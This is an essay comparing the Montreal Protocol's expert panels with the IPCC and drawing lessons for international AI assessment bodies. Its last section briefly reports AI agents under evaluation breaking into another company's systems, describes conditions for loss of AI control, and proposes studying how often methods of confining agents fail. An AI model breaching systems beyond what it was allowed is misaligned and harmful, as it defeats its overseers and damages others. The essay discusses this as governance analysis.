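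Someone else on the committee must also know enough to object. TEAP reports that a single company makes almost all pharmaceutical-grade HFCs and has said it will stop supplying HFC-134a in about 2030. Competitors cannot judge from their own manufacturing whether that date is necessary.

Competition between companies is no safeguard when a rule would hurt all of them. The treaty's exemption for raw materials benefits both chemical producers and their customers. The old assumption that only 0.5 per cent of this material escapes was the panel's own estimate from the early 1990s, based mainly on plants in the United States and the European Union. Its 2022 assessment raised the estimate to 3.6 per cent. For the 1.95 million tonnes that countries reported for 2024, that change raises estimated emissions from about 10,000 to about 70,000 tonnes a year.

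The low estimate could simply reflect well-run plants and too little data from elsewhere, and the panel itself corrected it. But nobody in the industry had a commercial reason to challenge it in the thirty years before the correction.

PFAS rules give competing companies a similar common interest. A company that sells carbon dioxide or ammonia refrigeration equipment would gain if governments banned fluorinated refrigerants. But its equipment often has seals, bearings and wiring insulation made from fluorinated polymers, so a ban on all PFAS would hurt it about as much as it would hurt its competitors. In July 2026 a group of governments, not a rival company, challenged what the panel had said.

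## Nomination, consensus and developing-country experts

Competing companies can check one another's claims only if the right people sit on a committee. Governments choose the members of TEAP and, together with the co-chairs, the members of its committees. They leave the choice of SAP and EEAP members largely to those panels' scientists.

### How experts join

An expert can join TEAP only if a government nominates them through its *national focal point*, the official who handles the treaty's business in that country. The Meeting of the Parties then appoints the expert for up to four years, and can reappoint them if the government nominates them again. The co-chairs of the technical options committees, who also sit on TEAP, go through the same procedure. Under the terms of reference that UNEP published as decision XXIV/8, nobody can be a member while representing a government under the Protocol.

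Committee co-chairs appoint the ordinary members of their committees after consulting TEAP. A government can nominate someone, or the co-chairs can suggest someone to the government, but the focal point must be consulted in either case. This can happen at any time of year, so a committee can fill a gap without waiting for the annual meeting. For a task force, TEAP's co-chairs can nominate members themselves.

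The parties have not adopted a nomination procedure for SAP or EEAP. SAP's co-chairs choose its authors, and EEAP seems to recruit in much the same way.

The four-year limit on TEAP and committee terms dates from 2011. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/10*, the parties set most existing TEAP memberships to expire at the end of 2013 and most committee memberships a year later, unless the members were reappointed. Fixed terms make it easier to bring in new people, but they also give governments some influence over their own experts. A TEAP member may not take instructions from a government but needs that government's nomination to stay, and the terms of reference do not stop a government from withholding the nomination because it disliked a finding.

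Short terms increase that hold. In one decision reproduced by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental treaties, the parties reappointed two TEAP co-chairs for four years but three *senior experts* for only one. Senior experts are members who supply knowledge the various co-chairs lack.

The terms of nine TEAP members and 67 of the 123 ordinary committee members expire at the end of 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 67 include all 38 ordinary members of the refrigeration committee. This is a sensible time for a change because the full assessment is due that December, but the refrigeration committee could lose a lot of experience at once.

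### The table of missing expertise

TEAP publishes a *matrix of needed expertise* at least once a year to show governments what kinds of people to nominate. This table lists the skills each committee lacks and often indicates whether the new member should come from a developing country. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026) calls the May 2026 version the basis for nominations. In that version, the fire suppression committee asked for people who knew about nuclear power plants, and the methyl bromide committee asked for specialists in quarantine pests.

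The experts already on the panel write this table, so it can omit gaps they do not notice. The refrigeration committee said it needed no additional expertise, even though all its members' terms were about to end. It presumably expected most of them to stay.

Governments can also ignore the table. In 2018, in decision XXX/15, the parties called for a review of TEAP's terms of reference, composition, balance, expertise and workload. A companion decision urged governments to look at the table and talk to TEAP's co-chairs before nominating anyone. The parties repeated this a year later in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/8*, with some practical additions:

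- Governments should use TEAP's standard nomination form.
- The Secretariat posts completed forms for TEAP nominees online, so that other delegations can read them before the parties decide.
- TEAP reports each year on how it and its committees have handled nominations, appointments, dismissals and replacements.

The parties also asked governments to consider nominating people who understood energy efficiency and safety standards, which had become more important with the Kigali Amendment. Delegates can now spot a weak nomination more easily, but TEAP's co-chairs still cannot veto one. They can only advise the government against it and hope the Meeting of the Parties agrees.

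### Consensus and dissent

TEAP and its committees must develop their reports by consensus, in closed meetings held only in English. If members cannot agree, the report must reflect minority views "appropriately". The rules do not specify how much space a dissenting view should get, or whether the report should name the people who hold it.

In 2003, the methyl bromide committee split over whether to recommend exemption requests that lacked technical data, and the disagreement was published. That November, the parties abolished the "noted" category for unverified claims, which gave the dissenters part of what they wanted, but the committee continued to give governments the benefit of the doubt. Because TEAP had not named the dissenters, delegates could not question them directly or check whether they had an interest in the outcome.

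In 1990 the parties set a date for ending halon production, although a minority of the technology panel's experts had thought it too early to set one.

TEAP can also dismiss members, including co-chairs whom the parties appointed, by a two-thirds vote. The dismissal clause lists no grounds, so a large majority could in theory use it against a persistent dissenter. TEAP's co-chairs must inform the member's government, and the member can appeal to the next Meeting of the Parties, which may be almost a year away. In the meantime, TEAP can appoint a temporary replacement after consulting the government that nominated the member.

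### Who serves in 2026

The parties want about half of the experts on TEAP and its committees to come from Article 5 parties. They have set no such goal for SAP or EEAP.

| Body | Members | From Article 5 parties | Share | Co-chairs from Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAP | 19 | 9 | 47% | 1 of 3 |
| Foams committee | 17 | 7 | 41% | 1 of 2 |
| Fire Suppression committee | 18 | 9 | 50% | 0 of 2 |
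| Medical and Chemicals committee | 36 | 14 | 39% | 1 of 3 |
| Methyl Bromide committee | 14 | 7 | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Refrigeration committee | 38 | 16 | 42% | 2 of 4 |
| EEAP | 32 | 6 | 19% | 0 of 2 |
| SAP (people at its review meeting) | 66 | 6 | 9% | 1 of 4 |

*Figures from the Ozone Secretariat, which appears to count the co-chairs of TEAP and its committees separately from members. That would give TEAP 22 seats, one more than its own list from May.*

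The SAP row counts people at one meeting because the Secretariat did not yet have a membership list. Many of the report's authors do not attend that meeting, so the share among authors could be quite different.

TEAP is close to the goal for developing-country membership, and experts from developing countries make up 43 per cent of the members of its five committees combined. They hold a smaller share of the committee co-chair positions, five of 13, and the co-chairs choose the other members.

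A committee can also reach the goal without recruiting anyone. When a working group reviewed the methyl bromide committee's procedures after the 2004 dispute over exemptions, the committee had 12 members from Article 5 countries and 27 from others, according to a note by the Ozone Secretariat. It now has seven of each, so the Article 5 share has risen from 31 to 50 per cent even though the number of Article 5 members has fallen by five.

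The "Article 5" category also covers very different countries. Of the refrigeration committee's 16 ordinary members from Article 5 parties, four are from China, three are from India and two are from Africa (Tunisia and Burkina Faso). None is from a Gulf state or a small island state. The table counts two of the 16, Sukumar Devotta of India and Bassam Elassaad of Lebanon, twice because they are also senior experts on TEAP. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Australia argued at a July 2026 meeting that senior experts should not sit on both bodies. At the same meeting, Senegal asked for more experts from developing countries, including African ones, and for mentoring to prepare them.

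### Money, time and language

The treaty's trust fund pays for developing-country experts to travel. From 2022 to 2025 it spent about $933,000 on 233 trips to panel and committee meetings, or roughly $4,000 a trip. It spent another $359,000 on 88 trips to meetings such as those of the Open-ended Working Group, where experts present their findings.

| Year | Developing-country trips to panel and committee meetings | Travel cost |
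|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | $161,038 |
| 2023 | 61 | $276,294 |
| 2024 | 63 | $179,175 |
| 2025 | 78 | $316,434 |

Experts from richer countries get much less financial help. Over the same four years, European Union projects and other outside sources paid for 22 of their trips to panel and committee meetings, including 15 to EEAP meetings. When Barbados asked about this in July 2026, TEAP had no estimate of how many of these experts needed support. If they drop out because nobody will pay, the developing-country share of members will rise, as it did on the methyl bromide committee, but the panel will lose their expertise.

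Travel funding may directly limit who attends SAP meetings. The trust fund supported six developing-country experts for the 2026 review meeting, and six attended. More funding would probably bring more reviewers from developing countries but would do less to increase the number of authors, because SAP assesses published research and much of the work on these gases comes from a few laboratories in richer countries.

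New monitoring stations could help with that, if local scientists run them and publish the results. Advisers to the parties have identified ten possible locations, in southern and South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have expressed interest in hosting stations, and in June 2026 the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee agreed to fund pilot projects. The parties failed to settle the terms for host countries that November, which will slow the work.

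A travel grant also does not replace lost working time. The foams committee is looking for people from small and medium-sized firms in places such as Latin America, the Middle East and southern Africa. A small firm may not be able to spare its best engineer for a week, and the engineer has to be comfortable arguing about technical details in English. The travel grants and nomination rules do little about either problem.

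The parties' decision to hold some technical meetings in person less often might make it easier for experts from developing countries to take part. It could also weaken the personal trust that Canan and Reichman considered so important to the panel's work.

### Does membership change the reports?

TEAP's work now regularly covers cooling in very hot climates and the needs of very small markets, two subjects that matter mainly to developing countries. Governments did much to bring this about through their decisions and questions, so the coverage is not good evidence that the experts' nationality made a difference.

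Having members from developing countries has not been enough to fill the gaps in evidence on hot climates. In July 2026 Bahrain asked the refrigeration committee how variable refrigerant flow systems, in which one outdoor unit can serve many rooms, perform in very hot countries. The committee had no evidence, although it had reported two months earlier that it needed no more expertise. A member from the Gulf might have known of unpublished trials, but if there were none, somebody would have to test the systems. By August, 23 governments, including those of Jordan, Oman and Qatar, had sent the Secretariat information about centres for sustainable cooling or energy-efficiency testing, which might be able to run such tests.

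Small countries have also supplied evidence through their delegates. Trinidad and Tobago told the July meeting what it had learned from testing the market for digital monitoring tools, which are relatively much more expensive for small countries. The Cook Islands and Samoa described the difficulties Pacific islands face. These comments came after the replenishment task force had finished its main report, but in time for the supplementary one. Most TEAP reports have no supplement, so a committee member who raises such a point while the text is still a draft has an advantage over a delegate.

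Members' experience probably matters most for practical details that seldom appear in journals. For example, the fire suppression committee, which had met in Cairo in 2023 and draws half its ordinary members from developing countries, knew about the limits of Egypt's cylinder-filling stations. The Medical and Chemicals committee, whose members include experts from Ghana, Bangladesh and Pakistan, warned in July 2026 that even small changes in inhaler prices could hurt patients and smaller companies in developing countries. These examples are only suggestive, because a well-informed European could have raised either point.

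A better test would compare a committee's reports before and after its membership changed. The methyl bromide committee is the obvious candidate, but its work also changed as exemption requests dwindled and it spent more time on quarantine uses.

The goal of drawing half its members from Article 5 countries is a crude guide to whom a committee should recruit next. A fifth ordinary member from China would raise the refrigeration committee's Article 5 share as much as a first member from Bahrain or Samoa would, but would be less likely to bring experience the committee lacks.

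## The ozone panels and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared

A committee that recruits an engineer from Samoa may look fairer to small island states. One that recruits an aircraft mechanic may give airlines more useful answers, and a longer outside review may make either committee's findings easier to believe. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, treat these as three separate qualities of scientific advice:

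- *Salience* is how relevant the advice is to a choice that someone faces, including whether it arrives in time.
- *Credibility* is whether that person thinks it meets scientific and technical standards.
- *Legitimacy* is whether that person thinks the process was unbiased and took their interests into account.

All three qualities depend on the audience, so the same report can be legitimate to Norway and not to India. Cash and colleagues argue that people will disregard advice if any one quality falls below some minimum, even if the other two are high. For example, the parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s because it did not address the decisions they had to make.

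Raising one quality can lower another. When officials help to plan a study, its questions are more likely to be useful, but the results may look political. Scientists who keep officials out protect their own credibility but may answer questions that nobody in government is asking. Some changes improve every quality, such as adding scientists from developing countries who know things the other authors do not.

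### The evidence for the framework

Cash and colleagues drew on earlier research, workshops with practitioners and their own case studies in four areas: water management on the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, farmers, state officials and scientists worked together on computer models of the local aquifer, with a farm adviser and a water manager from the area as go-betweens. Some water districts in Texas had no such links. When they wanted to limit pumping in the late 1990s, they had no model they could use to convince farmers or work out which limits would be effective.

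The group restated the argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). According to the article *Volcano alert level systems*, more than 30 case studies support the argument. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Mitchell, Clark and colleagues extended the approach to international assessments of subjects such as climate change and long-lived pollutants.

These cases make the framework plausible but are a weak test of it, because the researchers already knew which efforts had succeeded and had no independent way to measure the minimum levels of the three qualities. When governments ignore a report, one can always conclude afterwards that it had too little of one of them. Cash and colleagues also say they have found no formula for balancing the qualities. The framework is therefore better for identifying which qualities a procedure weakens than for predicting whether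 governments will act.

### The IPCC and its missing timetable

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, according to Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study for the designers of a panel on drug-resistant infections. The governments decide which reports to commission, agree the outlines, nominate authors and elect the experts who lead the work. Hundreds of unpaid authors then write the reports in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Each round of reports takes five to eight years. Governments *accept* the long chapters as a whole but *approve* the short summaries for policymakers line by line.

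Governments have been unable to agree when the next three reports should appear. Some want them finished in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement that is due in 2028. Others object that this would give the authors, whom the IPCC selected in August 2025, less than three years, and that scientists should not have to fit their work to a political event.

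In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion. All four would have the physical science report ready in April or May 2028, but the last of the three reports would arrive between September 2028 and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest timetable would deliver only one report before then.

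The dispute also delayed the IPCC's funding, because some countries rejected budgets they thought favoured a particular timetable. At an online meeting in December, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the result a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to.

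Both sides have a case under the framework. Finishing the reports earlier would make them more salient to the stocktake. But if authors and reviewers had to rush, the reports could lose credibility, and legitimacy among countries with few experts to spare.

### Six differences in design

Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence* that rules about participation, framing and scope help determine whether an assessment is salient, credible and legitimate enough to have an effect. The ozone panels and the IPCC differ on most of these rules.

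| Feature | Ozone panels | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The treaty's parties | Member governments, starting from an outline that experts draft |
| Who approves the text | The experts | Governments, line by line for the summaries |
| Length of cycle | Four years, with yearly updates | Five to eight years, with occasional special reports |
| Unpublished knowledge | TEAP relies on it, SAP does not | Allowed if authors justify it and reviewers can see it |
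| Treaty response | Parties must review their controls | Reports inform a five-yearly stocktake |
| Breadth | Ozone-depleting gases, their effects and their substitutes | Climate science, impacts and responses across the whole economy |

The ozone parties can order their panels to calculate what they need for their next decision, such as the cost of replenishing the Fund. This makes the answer relevant, but less credible when governments bargain over the method to influence the result. The IPCC's leaders have tried to keep its work separate from the climate negotiations. This helps its credibility, but negotiators cannot simply ask it to estimate the cost of a draft decision.

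Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's summaries legitimacy, because governments cannot easily dismiss a sentence they have agreed to. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, say that it secures political support from all the member governments. Hughes adds that officials learn about the science when they review the drafts. But approval also slows the process and weakens the summaries' credibility, since governments have reworded or removed passages for political reasons. Delegates may also have little time to prepare, because they often receive the final draft only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, according to *Politics of approval*.

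SAP's scientists finalize their own summary without government approval. This protects the summary's credibility, but it also meant that Russia's delegate could deny in July 2026 that nitrous oxide had anything to do with ozone and not contradict a text Russia had approved. Government approval only partly solves this problem. In December 2018, Russia, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the yearly climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary.

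Frequent reports are more relevant to delegates because they are less likely to be out of date when needed. But they leave less time for review, which can reduce their credibility. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel planned to give outside reviewers about a month for its 2026 assessment. The IPCC's procedures (2013) normally give experts eight weeks to review the first draft, and governments and experts at least eight weeks to review the second. The IPCC then publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

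An engineer on a TEAP committee can tell colleagues that a refrigerant failed in a factory trial, even if nobody has published the result. This makes TEAP's advice more relevant to companies and officials who have to choose a substitute. It also makes the advice less credible, because outsiders cannot check the claim, and less legitimate, because the engineer's employer may have an interest in the answer. IPCC authors could use such a trial only if they justified doing so and made the evidence available to reviewers, which a company might not allow. SAP is stricter still and cites only papers that journals have accepted.

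Article 6 requires the parties to review their controls after receiving the ozone panels' reports, which makes the reports relevant to their decisions. The Paris Agreement's global stocktake is a similar occasion for using the IPCC's reports, but it has no list of controls to review. Linking reports to reviews also gives governments more reason to fight over a report's contents and timing, which can damage its legitimacy. The ozone panels avoid most of the fighting over timing because the treaty sets the longest permitted interval between assessments and the parties fix the delivery date when they choose the topics.

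The IPCC covers subjects that matter to very different countries, from sea-level rise to the cost of closing coal plants. This breadth adds to its legitimacy, but an official with one narrow decision to make may find too little detail in its reports. TEAP's narrower remit makes its work more relevant to ozone delegates. But experts with a narrow remit can also neglect side effects, and some of the first substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were strong greenhouse gases.

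### The joint report of 2005

HFCs were useful replacements for CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, but the Kyoto Protocol, the climate agreement of 1997, included them among the greenhouse gases that developed countries had to limit. A company that switched to HFCs could therefore be helping to meet the goals of the Montreal Protocol while making those of the Kyoto Protocol harder to meet.

In 2002 the parties to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the main climate treaty, invited the IPCC and TEAP to report jointly on the problem. The ozone parties agreed that November. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/10* asked for one integrated report by early 2005, which the ozone working group would consider only as far as it concerned ozone depletion.

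UNFCCC's *Relationship between efforts to protect the stratospheric ozone layer and efforts to* (2003) sets out the plan for the joint report. The IPCC and TEAP each supplied three members of a steering committee. The IPCC's physical science group coordinated the chapters on the atmosphere, and its group on limiting climate change shared the chapters on alternatives with TEAP. TEAP also coordinated a chapter on supply and demand.

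TEAP's influence is clearest in the structure of *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (Metz, Kuijpers and colleagues, 2005), which covers refrigeration, air conditioning, foams, medical aerosols and fire protection one by one, much as TEAP's committees divide their work. The report estimated that containing gases better, recovering old gas and using more substitutes could roughly halve the emissions expected in 2015, measured by their warming effect.

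But the IPCC's rules governed the text. The steering committee could only propose authors to the IPCC's bureau, and governments approved the summary before its release in April 2005. The chapter on supply had to use existing forecasts of demand and public information about factories, which ruled out much of the private knowledge that TEAP normally uses. The plan set aside more money for the approval session (844,800 Swiss francs) than for the authors' four working meetings (631,400), though the session was also supposed to deal with a report on carbon storage.

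The two treaties used the report very differently. According to UNFCCC (2005), the climate convention's scientific advisory body noted the need for further research and invited the ozone treaty's secretariat to tell it by May 2006 how the ozone parties had considered the report. Under the ozone treaty, TEAP wrote a supplement, the Ozone Secretariat held a workshop, and the two reports led to a list of possible measures. TEAP then assessed those measures, and delegates had that study before them when they accelerated the HCFC phase-out in 2007.

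Delegates to both treaties had received the same report, so the way it was prepared cannot explain why the ozone parties did more with it. The ozone parties had HCFC limits that they could tighten by adjustment, a fund to help pay for the change and a technology panel to work out the details. Parties to the climate convention had less to decide, because the Kyoto Protocol already covered HFCs and let countries choose which greenhouse gases to cut. The report did not quickly solve the problem that had prompted it, since the ozone parties did not agree to control HFCs until 2016.

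The joint report is also some evidence that an assessment approved line by line can still be useful for practical decisions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could act on it, although they needed TEAP to add detail afterwards.

### Better design or an easier problem?

Parson credits TEAP's committees with solving technical problems as well as describing solutions, and has argued that governments should use the same approach for climate change.

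The sociologist Reiner Grundmann is much more sceptical that the way experts organise their advice explains the difference between ozone and climate policy. In a 2006 article, he noted that governments agreed the Montreal Protocol without a scientific consensus, but agreed to much weaker measures on climate change despite having the broad consensus that the IPCC's founders had thought necessary. He gave more weight to pressure from leading countries and to public expectations that governments would act.

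The dates support Grundmann, because governments signed the Protocol two years before its panels first reported. But his comparison weakens the idea that governments need an IPCC-style consensus more than it weakens Parson's proposal, because Parson mainly claims that technical experts made further cuts possible once the treaty existed.

The ozone treaty's own record is a better test of how much the nature of the problem matters, because TEAP has used broadly similar procedures for very different chemicals. Companies gave up CFC solvents far sooner than halon in aircraft, and they gave up methyl bromide mainly where the treaty limited it. Available substitutes and legal limits explain these differences much better than the panels' procedures do.

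Climate change is harder to address than ozone depletion. Few companies made CFCs, which were usually a minor part of a product's cost, whereas fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Even if the IPCC had used TEAP's procedures, it would have faced the same resistance from countries that export oil or depend on coal.

HFCs allow a closer comparison because both treaties have dealt with them. The Kigali Amendment sets specific limits for developed and developing countries, whereas the Kyoto Protocol set none for developing countries. This favours the ozone treaty, but its panels were only one of its advantages. It also had the Fund, restrictions on trade with non-parties and long experience of phasing out similar gases in the same industries.

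The IPCC's procedures may also result partly from the difficulty of its subject. Hughes reports that the politics around the IPCC's work grew as governments took more interest in it. Ozone delegates are similarly political when a panel's answer could cost them money, as they were in the negotiations over how TEAP should estimate the Fund's needs. If the IPCC let its authors approve their own summaries, governments with a lot to lose might ignore them.

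Industry's behaviour also depends on its incentives, as well as on the rules for taking part. Business groups could once speak during the IPCC's approval sessions. In 1995 observers saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to delay the proceedings, and the IPCC then restricted such participation. Unlike the companies on TEAP's committees, most members of the coalition faced no binding controls and stood to gain from delay. Inviting their engineers onto a technical committee would probably not have changed those incentives by itself.

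Parson's proposal is therefore most convincing for industries, such as refrigeration, where governments have already set limits and companies can test alternatives fairly quickly. In cattle farming or coal mining, a committee could still compare the technical options, but governments would also have to decide who should bear the losses, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

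## What the ozone panels suggest for AI assessment bodies

Two international groups of experts now assess artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The other group writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned.

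| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40 members with three-year terms | More than 100 authors |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them |
| Full reports | One a year; preliminary report on 1 July 2026 | 2025 and 2026 editions |
| Shorter reports | First thematic brief on 21 September 2026 | Two updates in late 2025 |
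| Governments' role | The General Assembly appointed the members | More than 30 countries and organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated an advisory panel |

Neither body recommends policy. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, according to its Office of the Chair (*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). He also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. His two roles bring experience to the UN panel, but they make agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than if different people led them.

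People who write about AI bodies usually compare them with the IPCC. UNEP (2023) reviewed the ozone panels as a possible model, but for a new panel on chemicals and waste. Velasco and colleagues mention the ozone panels only in passing in their brief on the AI panel. Most of the lessons for AI are therefore inferences from the ozone record, and AI specialists have proposed only parts of them.

### A duty to consider the findings

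The parties to the Montreal Protocol must review their controls after their panels report, but no government has to respond when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts up to two days a year. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything.

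The next report, the panel's first comprehensive one, is due for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs must then consult governments on shared priorities to prepare for a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. During that review, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. Governments could therefore decide the panel's future soon after reading its report, so the panel's members have a reason to avoid offending them.

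A duty to review controls, like the one in Article 6, would have little to apply to in AI, because there is no AI treaty with controls to adjust. Governments could accept a weaker duty, such as answering each report in writing and stating which of their rules they intend to change. This is an inference from Article 6, and the ozone record suggests that such a duty would not guarantee action. The parties have known about the harm from nitrous oxide since at least 2010 and still do not control it.

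The European Union comes closer to the ozone arrangement because it already has binding rules on AI. The European Commission (2025) has provided for a separate scientific panel to support enforcement of the AI Act and advise the office that oversees it.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University argues in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that global technical consensus is a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI harms. The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample, since governments agreed to it without one. The AI assessment bodies are at much the same stage as the joint ozone assessment of 1985, which came before any binding limits.

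### Dividing hazard, harm and remedies

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have separate panels for the hazard, the harm it does and the technical options. The UN's AI panel covers all three itself, in seven domains that range from AI science to child safety.

*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel wrote much more about advanced models and catastrophic risk than about the harms of existing systems, and notes that this emphasis matches the research of some of its most prominent members. The paper does not question those members' integrity, but it asks the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics. Separate panels like the Montreal Protocol's would guarantee each subject its own experts, whoever was in charge.

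*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested four working groups, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. The first two would separate the study of hazards from the study of harms, roughly as SAP and EEAP do, but no group would have TEAP's main task of judging what industry could do differently.

If it followed TEAP's example, an AI committee on technical options would study one use at a time. For software agents with internet access, it might compare several ways of confining them and report how often each method failed, how much it slowed the agent, what it cost and which companies already used it. A government could then judge whether a rule requiring confinement was realistic. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) discusses some technical responses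 in less detail, including harder tests, monitoring after release and methods for examining a model's inner workings.

Such a committee might also answer an objection that Salvaggio (2026) raises in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that this leaves out the people who build them, whereas the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred in 2019 to "human-defined objectives". The wording could matter because the EU's AI Act borrowed heavily from a later OECD definition. But as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel also says that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. A technical options committee would find it hard to overlook developers, because it would be studying their decisions.

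Assessment work is harder to divide among panels for AI than for ozone. The Scientific Assessment Panel can assess how much CFC-12 depletes ozone without knowing which product released it, but the danger from an AI model depends on its safeguards, the tools it can use and the people using it. Experts on the hazard would therefore need to know about the technical options from the start. Forty people are also too few for three panels like these, since the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees alone have 139 members.

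### Questions from governments between reports

AI changes too quickly for the ozone panels' four-year cycle. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow about three- to eightfold between annual reports and more than a hundredfold over four years.

The AI bodies already publish short studies quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident that September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) reported that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment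 that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

The main difference from the ozone task forces is that the UN's AI panel, not governments, chooses the question. The panel writes briefs "as it deems necessary", and the resolution gives governments no procedure for requesting one. If several governments wanted to know what it would cost to test every advanced model before release, they could suggest the topic but not commission the study.

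Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the UN AI panel's administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The ozone parties' bargaining over the Multilateral Fund estimate is a good argument for the richer countries' position.

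One compromise, again an inference, would be to have governments ask questions publicly and let the panel decide how to answer them. The panel would also need the right to refuse requests, since TEAP's experience suggests that delegates will ask for more than volunteers can deliver.

Oweke also warns that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The panel released its September brief as an "advance unedited version". Like TEAP's task forces, the panel could publish a supplement after governments had asked questions. Morse and colleagues similarly suggest that working groups publish preliminary drafts and finalise them after consulting the main expert committee.

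### Company staff on the UN panel

Oweke reports that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Judging by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Another member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, and a few have founded smaller companies. Industry's share is still well below the 37 per cent of TEAP and committee members who work for companies.

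Oweke doubts that the panel can protect itself from these companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. Tucker and colleagues are more concerned about disclosure. Members must declare their interests when nominated and keep the declarations up to date, but the panel had not published individual declarations when its preliminary report came out. It named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture.

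In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Unlike TEAP, the UN panel is not required to have a procedure for excluding members from particular discussions, and the resolution does not require it to publish members' disclosures. The panel could adopt both measures without removing anyone. Tucker and colleagues recommend similar measures, along with a standing committee on conflicts of interest.

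Others would keep company staff off the main body. The European Commission says experts on the EU's panel should be independent of companies that provide AI. Morse and colleagues would bar current industry and government employees from their main expert committee, but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. They would also create an industry council to comment on drafts.

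Velasco and colleagues argue that earlier panels dealt mainly with academic or public-sector science and have not fully confronted the problem of using private expertise while managing conflicts of interest. They omit an important exception, TEAP, which has dealt with this problem for more than thirty years. The omission could matter in practice because Lucia Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the AI panel's secretariat.

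### Would AI companies check one another?

TEAP benefited from including many users of the gases, as well as companies that sold substitutes. Other organizations could play similar roles in assessing AI. Hospitals and banks know how well a model works for them, and a company that sells monitoring software has a reason to object if a developer says monitoring is impossible. Rival developers may know enough to challenge one another's technical claims.

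Users of AI know less about the models they use than refrigerator manufacturers knew about new refrigerants. A manufacturer could run a compressor on a new gas for a year and examine the wear. A bank that uses an AI model can count its mistakes, but cannot inspect its internal workings if the developer keeps the model private. The bank is also unlikely to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

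The substitutes are also less satisfactory. A refrigerator could keep food just as cold without CFCs, but some of AI's dangers come from the abilities that customers pay for. A model that can find security flaws for a company to repair may also find them for a criminal. Substitution probably works best for narrow tasks, such as reading one type of medical scan, where a specialised system may do the job without the wider abilities of a general-purpose model.

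Companies on TEAP also expected controls. Without binding limits on AI, a developer with an expensive safeguard gains much less by proving that its rivals could afford one. And all the leading developers might oppose a limit on capabilities.

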